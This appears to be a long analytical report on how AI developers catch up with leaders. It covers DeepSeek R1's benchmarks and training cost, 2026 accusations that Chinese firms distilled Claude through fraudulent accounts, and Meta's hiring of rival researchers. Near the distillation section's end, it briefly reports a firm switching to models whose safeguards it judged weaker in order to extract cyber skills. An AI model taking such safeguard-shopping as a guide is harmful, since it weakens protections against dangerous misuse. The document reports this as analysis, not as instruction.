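DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what reasoning training added. The o1 scores come from OpenAI's reports on the December version, because DeepSeek found it hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
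| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was about level with o1 in maths and programming but far behind on factual questions. On GPQA Diamond it scored slightly below even o1-preview, which had scored 73.3%. The extra training stages after R1-Zero hardly changed the maths score but improved competitive programming and instruction-following much more. On one instruction-following test, R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

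R1 may have seen the test problems during training. DeepSeek removed passages that overlapped with test questions, but this wouldn't catch reworded problems. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, so memorised answers can't explain most of R1's ability.

Guo and colleagues put the cost of R1's training at $294,000, assuming that each chip rents for $2 an hour.

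| Item | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The $294,000 leaves out salaries, the earlier experiments on smaller models and the base model. DeepSeek separately put the cost of training the base model at about $5.6 million, which also excluded earlier research and trial runs. The $294,000 is more useful as an estimate of the computing cost of adding reasoning to a strong model DeepSeek already had, once it knew which method worked, than as the full cost of making R1. That was very cheap compared with Meta's final run for its copy of GPT-3, which had cost almost six times as much.

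### Why catching up took only months

Much of the idea was already public. Besides the work on step-by-step prompting and STaR, DeepSeek had published its group-based training method in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. The method raised a small model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful gain but little indication of what would happen with a much larger model and longer answers. Other companies were also experimenting. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that Anthropic already had its models write thinking text that users couldn't see, though OpenAI took the idea much further.

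OpenAI's announcement showed rivals that training a model to reason was worth a serious effort, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that building nuclear weapons was. Unlike the bombing, OpenAI's graphs also showed where further gains would come from, but they didn't show rivals exactly what to do. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct. It also tried a tree search like the one used by the Go program AlphaGo, but couldn't get it to keep improving the model. Knowing that some method worked presumably made it easier to keep looking after these failures.

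Suitable base models were also ready, or nearly so. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but these made no meaningful progress on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters improved a lot. DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion, in December 2024, less than a month before R1. The November preview was a smaller model, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Part of the wait between November and January may therefore have been for the larger base model rather than the reasoning method.

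DeepSeek had to build almost nothing. Its two main training runs used 512 chips for about 198 and 80 hours, or less than 12 days altogether. By comparison, the Soviet Union spent 32 months building plants and producing plutonium for its first bomb, and the companies that followed GPT-3 often lacked enough chips. DeepSeek could also find out quickly whether an attempt had worked, because software checked the answers. A Chinese chipmaker would have to process many wafers to find out whether a new lithography machine worked.

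### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's outputs

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. This could mean that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning or that DeepSeek's models learned from the answers of older OpenAI models such as GPT-4, and the evidence for these two possibilities is quite different.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so copying it directly would have been difficult. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is also hard to reconcile with the charge that DeepSeek copied it directly. The model had no worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, and its AIME score rose by 62 points as it learned from its own attempts. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so this evidence depends partly on trusting DeepSeek. But other researchers have since trained models with the same kind of method, as in *Reasoning Curriculum*, so secret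 help from o1 isn't needed to explain why it worked.

The second version is more plausible, and DeepSeek concedes part of it. Guo and colleagues write that the base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add these answers in the last phase of the base model's training. Even accidental exposure could have helped, because reinforcement learning works only if the base model sometimes produces a correct answer.

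As a further check, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason better without seeing o1's output. It is weaker evidence about R1, which scored far higher, and it doesn't rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already widespread on the web.

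DeepSeek's statement about web pages also covers only the base model. R1 was fine-tuned partly on examples from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and the statement doesn't establish where all of those came from. R1 probably got its reasoning mainly from its own training, though its base model had benefited to an unknown extent from OpenAI's work. Distillation can transfer reasoning when the full chain of thought is visible, as DeepSeek showed by using R1's outputs to teach smaller models.

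### Copying or simultaneous discovery

Reasoning training comes closer to being a missing piece than anything in the GPT-3 and GPT-4 cases. DeepSeek-V3 had the knowledge and language ability it needed, but with ordinary fine-tuning it solved only 39.2% of AIME problems. Reasoning training let the same base model solve about twice as many, and cost a tiny fraction of what the base model had.

But it was a missing piece mainly for problems whose answers software can check quickly. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. In DeepSeek's comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% on it, slightly ahead of both o1 and R1, though it wasn't a reasoning model of this kind. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each answer took too long. Better reasoning also did little for factual knowledge, as R1's SimpleQA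 score shows.

Rivals could read about step-by-step reasoning, rewards for correct answers and DeepSeek's training method before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, so o1 didn't depend on a single secret idea. OpenAI's advantage was knowing that these methods would work extremely well together on a strong enough model, with enough training.

The timing suggests that rivals were already close to building reasoning models and that they followed OpenAI's lead. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba released their first reasoning models within 11 days of each other, about ten weeks after o1-preview. That is too soon for a company to have built everything from nothing. Yet none of them had released a comparable model before OpenAI did, and Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, described Alibaba's model as "clearly inspired by" o1. It would be a strange coincidence if all three had been working independently and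 finished just after OpenAI's announcement. The announcement may also have led companies to release unfinished models early, which would exaggerate how closely they finished together.

If OpenAI had kept o1 entirely private, DeepSeek would probably still have matched it, but later. A reasonable guess is about six months later, which is what Cottier estimated for GPT-3. The 130 days mostly measure how far behind DeepSeek was when OpenAI showed it which approach to pursue. A company without a base model like V3 would have needed much longer, even with the same information.

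DeepSeek's publication of its recipe made further copying easier. Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes the developers as saying that it performed comparably to R1 with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Alibaba was also building on its own preview from the previous November, so the quick release wasn't due only to R1's recipe.

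R1 also followed o1 unusually quickly. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around R1's release and had grown since.

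## The distillation campaigns against Claude

By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of training their own models on answers from Claude, its family of AI models. The largest campaign it described involved over 151 million exchanges in about three months. This practice, called distillation, is probably one reason rivals now catch up so quickly. But a rival still needs a strong model of its own to train, and a rough calculation suggests that distillation saves it months rather than years.

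### Training on another model's answers

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picking one, and repeating. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which in this case is

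L = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

where pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the student's. The other form of distillation uses only the text that the teacher wrote:

L = −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher chose at position t. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. With natural logarithms, the first loss is 0.97. The second is 0.69 if the teacher wrote the first word and 1.39 if it wrote either of the others. Over many answers, the second loss averages 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 1.39, which is also 0.97. Training on written answers therefore has the same effect in the long run, but each answer carries less information, so the student needs more of them.

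Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that paid services don't show customers the full probabilities, which rules out the first form. They have to show the text, because customers are paying for it. So by distillation, people now usually mean the second form.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the Chinese firms had broken their terms of service, because the firms aimed to train competing models. She describes this as a breach of contract.

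Distillation resembles reverse engineering in that the rival learns from the finished product. But someone who takes a machine apart still has to work out how to make each part, and the Shenzhen team got stuck at that step with its EUV mirrors. In distillation, training does much of that work automatically by adjusting the weights of the rival's model until it writes answers similar to the original model's. Lithography has no equivalent process, since a worse machine can't be improved by feeding it chips that ASML's machine printed.

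The drawback of distillation is that the rival learns little about how the developer built the teacher model. An engineer who has worked out how to make a mirror may be able to make a better one, but a company with millions of Claude's answers doesn't know how Anthropic trained Claude or how to train its successor.

### Anthropic's account of February 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

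| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

An agentic model carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Anthropic thinks the companies chose the areas where Claude stood out most from other models. They wanted to train directly on some of Claude's answers. Other requests produced tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against set criteria, and these scores served as the reward.

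Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In Mansfield's 1985 survey, rivals usually took six to twelve months to learn how a new product worked. MiniMax could start collecting a new model's outputs within a day, without learning how the model worked. It still had to train a model on those outputs, so a day was only the time it needed to start copying.

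Anthropic says it linked accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Only Anthropic has the full logs, so outsiders can't check the counts. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Many people online were unsympathetic to Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had itself agreed the year before to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

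### Accusations and denials through the rest of 2026

Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, addressed the issue in a memo on 23 April. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he complained that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes him as referring to performance on select benchmarks. A model can do well on those without broadly matching the model it was distilled from.

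In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba had not replied when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times went to press. The paper quoted a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The letter gave new momentum to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill still in committee that would restrict foreign use of American technology through cloud services, according to Fortune (2026).

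The sharpest dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. Within a week, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had built it by distilling Claude Fable 5, using an internal platform for large-scale distillation (The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026)). Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. He attributed its performance to new architecture and training methods (李's *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (2026)), including a training method that he said got the results of 40 trillion tokens from 20 trillion. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked the release of K3's weights, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

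Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joked that if the charge were true, the company deserved a Guinness record. By his dates, Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which left 15 days to research, distil, train and launch a frontier model (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). His first date seems to be wrong, since scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the interval at 37 days. That is still far too short to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it might be long enough to train on Fable's answers in the last stages. The dates therefore make it less likely that K3 is a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out that Fable's answers helped.

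Researchers complained that Washington had offered no evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce made the same objection on 27 July and promised to defend Chinese companies against the sanctions American officials were threatening (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

More evidence came in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The new counts were much larger.

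| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (maker of the GLM models) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, though some had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's replies to those customers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. Anthropic also accused MiniMax again and added SenseTime, but gave no counts for either.

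The September account supports the charge that Moonshot distilled Claude, but gives little support to the White House's version of it. Anthropic says Moonshot mainly used its Opus models and doesn't mention Fable in that case. Only one case in the document involved Fable or a stronger model, and it was probably Zhipu's.

The US government's strongest statement came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and another developer, StepFun (MeriTalk). The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy (CyberScoop).

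### How much text that could be

The amount of text is the number of exchanges times their average length. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. This may be too high, because each request in agentic work usually repeats the conversation so far, so the same text is counted many times. The table therefore includes a lower assumption of 1,000 new tokens per exchange.

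| Campaign | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February account | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February account | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

The advisory mentions billions of tokens across millions of interactions. These figures are too imprecise to settle the question, but they fit the lower assumption better.

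DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax would be 0.1% to 2.8% of that, so Claude's answers could not have replaced pretraining. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent, needs far fewer tokens. Lambert's team used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for Olmo 3, and he thinks ten times as many would be reasonable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's set for teaching smaller models to reason like R1 had about 4 billion.

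MiniMax and Moonshot may therefore have collected enough data for a whole post-training set, even on the low assumption. Lambert agrees that this much data could make a meaningful difference. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and probably the work of a small team. That was reasonable in February, but DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July are too many to dismiss that way.

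### What a student picks up

Early experiments suggested that distillation posed little threat to the leading AI companies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, except on tasks similar to those in their training data. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. Using a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

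This changed with reasoning models in early 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had made for R1. Epoch AI lists the scores of four of them, which are based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, next to R1's.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
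| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek's paper describes training these students by ordinary fine-tuning on written text, although Epoch AI describes them as having learned from R1's full probabilities. An outsider could use this fine-tuning method with any service that displayed its model's reasoning.

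DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps, it solved 47% of the AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. For a small model, distillation from a strong teacher worked better than reinforcement learning alone and took less compute.

Distillation can work with very little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50%, above o1-preview's 44.6%. Training on 1,000 problems picked at random gave only 36.7%. Using the full pool of 59,000 gave 53.3%, 3.3 percentage points more than the selected 1,000.

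The s1 team's explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen plenty of reasoning during pretraining, and the examples taught it to use what it had learned. That would also explain most of the contrast with 2023, when imitators had weaker base models and ChatGPT's answers showed little of the reasoning behind them. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much a company gained. If 1,000 good examples can nearly double a score, 150,000 exchanges could be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

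Two other results from 2025 bear on how much a follower needs the best closed model as its teacher. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent, but the base model solved more of the problems given enough attempts. Distilled models solved some that the base model never did, so a teacher seems to add something that practice alone may not. But in *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which anyone can download, was a better teacher than R1 even though it scored lower on some of the reasoning tests they were targeting.

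By 2026 Anthropic had run its own distillation experiments. It reports significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The gains also spread to subjects that the examples barely covered, which is the opposite of the 2023 result. Anthropic hasn't given the scores or the size of the student models, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

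### How much of the gap distillation closes

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the campaigns as a response to China's shortage of computing power. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from another Washington policy group, also treats them as a serious threat to the American lead, but concedes that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese companies' own engineering.

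The timing in SCSP's own chart fits poorly with the stronger claims. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The American agencies say large-scale extraction had begun by late 2024, so the gap grew during the first year in which they are confident it was happening. It might have grown faster without distillation.

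Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months. Adding a teacher model's answers to a training set is itself a research problem, and sometimes makes the student model worse. His main argument is that another model's answers can't replace the attempts a model generates itself during reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the best models' ability.

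Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He thinks such data mostly gives reinforcement learning a good starting point, and R1-Zero worked without one. A company that lost access to Claude could pay experts to write out solutions, as American developers already do, or have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the correct answers. Either would raise its costs without stopping it. In his experience, the main difficulty is building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on and reliable ways to check its answers.

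The September evidence matters most here, because Anthropic says the companies used Claude to help set up reinforcement learning. It says Alibaba used Claude to develop its reinforcement learning environments, Zhipu used it to write tasks and solutions and judge other models' outputs, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the settings in which programmers had been working. So although reinforcement learning can't use a rival's answers, Claude can still help set the problems and grade the work. How much this sped anyone up is unknown. Some of it was closer to ordinary engineering work than to distillation, and many other models could do it.

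Epoch AI takes a position between the two camps. It guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one part of the method, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction.

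A saving in compute can be turned very roughly into time. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of s, it is worth 12 × log₁₀(s) months:

- a factor of 2 saves 3.6 months
- a factor of 3 saves 5.7 months
- a factor of 5 saves 8.4 months.

The tenfold growth rate is an assumption, and if growth were slower, each saving in compute would save more time. The calculation also treats compute as the follower's only constraint. Still, if the usual lag is now three to seven months, losing all distillation might double it. The lag would then be closer to the 12 to 14 months of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era than to the four years of the atomic bomb.

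Most of the people in this dispute have a stake in it. Anthropic sells the product that the Chinese companies allegedly copied, and has long supported export controls on chips. Lambert and Beren both build models with the kind of data under dispute. The sceptics are probably right that distillation isn't the main cause of Chinese progress, and the federal agencies' claim that it is the core of the companies' strategy goes beyond the public evidence. But the experiments since 2025 make it hard to believe that distillation helps only a little.

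### Borrowing from Chinese models

American companies use Chinese models too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have launched products built on Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese commerce ministry says that nearly 200 American start-ups asked Washington not to cut off their access to such models. It also claims that many American AI companies have distilled Chinese ones, but names none. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on DeepSeek data, but does not present them as established.

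Building on R1, whose licence allows it, is different from using fake accounts to get around a ban. But permission affects the length of the lag less than who gains more from the copying. Published Chinese methods help the leaders as well as other followers, and Epoch AI argues that leaders and followers therefore copy ideas from each other. Distillation usually helps the company with the weaker model more, because it has more to learn from the stronger model's answers.

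### When a developer blocks its rivals

Since February, Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts and can require suspicious users to prove who they are. It blocks requests that show patterns typical of distillation and tries to trace accounts to a company so that it can ban them together. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training. Google also began hiding Gemini's reasoning, which the s1 team had relied on being able to read. Lambert thinks Google's likely motive was fear of distillation.

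These measures also hurt ordinary customers, who may want to see how a model reached its answer. They don't seem to have stopped the campaigns, since the September counts were much larger than the February ones, though better detection could explain part of the increase. Lambert expects that preventing distillation completely would be almost impossible while developers sell access to their best models, and much harder than restricting chip shipments.

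A rival blocked from copying one model can also switch to another, so the block delays it only to the extent that the second model is worse to learn from. Zhipu tried to learn cyber skills from Fable, but the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

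## Meta's rebuilt laboratory and the movement of researchers

A company that can't copy a rival's model can still hire the people who built it. Meta did this in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had fallen well behind those of its rivals. Nine months later it released Muse Spark, which independent testers ranked behind only three other models. The new staff probably helped Meta catch up faster, but it is hard to tell by how much, because Meta also had vast computing power and could read DeepSeek's published methods.

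### Meta's position in 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. It scored 132.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 139.3 for DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's o3, released eleven days later, scored 146.8. The first model to score clearly above Maverick was o1-preview, released almost seven months before it, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had come within half a point of Maverick's score in May 2024. Meta therefore reached this level seven to ten months after its rivals.

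The launch also damaged trust in Meta's own test results. The company later admitted using special unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get better scores (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). At the end of June 2025, more than nine months after o1-preview, Meta still had no reasoning model.

Meta had plenty of money to rebuild its laboratory. It planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), up from $28 billion of capital spending in 2023. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that Meta signed four researchers from OpenAI on 27 June. Three days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 11 hires in a memo to staff and said he wanted to reach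 the frontier "in the next year or so". Seven of the 11 came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame, according to *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025). Some of Meta's offers were reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares.

Going by the careers Zuckerberg listed, eight of the 11 had worked on reasoning models, which Meta lacked. Trapit Bansal had pioneered reinforcement learning on chains of thought at OpenAI. Jack Rae had worked on reasoning for Google's Gemini 2.5 and had earlier led DeepMind's work on Gopher, its early response to GPT-3. Meta was also losing know-how, since several important Llama researchers had gone to competitors.

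### What a researcher carries

Papers mostly report what worked. DeepSeek was unusual in describing two methods that had failed. A researcher who changes companies knows about many more failures than any company publishes. Suppose a team has ten plausible ideas, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. Trying them one at a time in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, or 11 weeks. Someone who already knows which idea works needs only one test, or two weeks. A company with enough chips can also finish in two weeks by testing all ten at once, so knowing which ideas fail saves a rich company less time than a poorer one. This doesn't apply to failures that appear only in very large models, because even Meta can't afford ten full-size training runs at once.

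Researchers also know which settings work at scale. A learning rate that suits a small model can ruin the training of a large one. Developers deal with this by training a series of small models and fitting a curve such as

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text), C is the training compute, and a and b are constants. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that b was about 0.05 for language models. With so small an exponent, a recipe that lowers the loss by just 2% is worth about 1.5 times as much compute, because (1/0.98)^(1/0.05) ≈ 1.5. Six such improvements, if they don't interfere with each other, multiply to a little over ten. What an experienced researcher brings may therefore be a collection of small improvements rather than one missing piece, and any one of them might look too minor to publish.

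Researchers also have to judge a training run while it is still going. When the loss suddenly jumps, they must decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved version or start again. At $2 an hour per chip, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day, so a week spent on a doomed run wastes over $3 million. Meta published a logbook of decisions like these from training its copy of GPT-3, but reading about them is probably a poor substitute for having made them.

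All this knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2025 knew how it had built o3 and could bring Meta roughly up to that point, but OpenAI kept working after that person left. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had a different problem, because much of what they needed had never been inside ASML.

### What the law lets them take

Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where a state law dating from 1872 voids almost any contract that stops a person from working in a lawful trade. An OpenAI researcher can therefore resign on Friday and start at Meta on Monday. Britain allows some non-compete agreements, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them there to keep some staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Rivals now copy AI capabilities within a few months, so much of what a researcher knows would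 be obsolete after a year's wait.

Trade-secret law still applies in California. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. This excludes the general skill an engineer picks up in a job but can include the results of failed experiments, since knowing that an expensive process won't work saves a competitor money. These protections are very hard to enforce. A company can't easily prove that an engineer skipped a bad idea because of what happened at a previous employer, and California courts won't block someone from taking a job just because they would inevitably use what they remember.

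Copying files is much easier to prove, and recent suits between AI companies have largely been about that. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged misconduct by the departing employees but not enough by OpenAI itself. She let xAI file a new one. A company that hires people for what they remember, and makes sure they bring no documents, seems fairly safe legally.

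Employers can also raise pay. After Meta's hiring spree, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but Semafor notes that he also hinted at a pay review.

### What studies of mobility found

Studies of older industries give decent support to the idea that job-hopping spreads knowledge. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Other Californian clusters had similarly high rates, but Californians outside the computer industry moved no more than people elsewhere. This suggests that California's non-compete rule is part of the cause, though the rule evidently matters only in some industries. Michigan provides a cleaner test because its legislature began allowing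 non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that inventors there changed employers less often after the change, especially those with narrow specialities.

More movement of researchers doesn't necessarily mean more copying. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) tracked semiconductor patents and found that knowledge spread locally where patent holders moved between local firms, most clearly in Silicon Valley. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) found that a firm learned more from the engineers it hired when it was less tied to its own past methods and when their expertise was far from its own. Both conditions fit Meta in 2025 fairly well, because it was rebuilding its methods and had never released a reasoning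 model. But patents record only knowledge that people chose to publish, so these studies provide little evidence about tacit knowledge.

The figures for AI companies are cruder. The venture capital firm SignalFire, in its *State of Talent Report* (2025), found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. By October 2026 an Anthropic model led the main independent index. This is weak evidence that hiring produced the lead, since good researchers also like to join a company that is already doing well.

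Chinese companies seem to depend less on people who have worked abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever held a position at an American institution. DeepSeek therefore didn't rely mainly on returning emigrants to match o1-preview in 130 days.

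### Muse Spark and its successors

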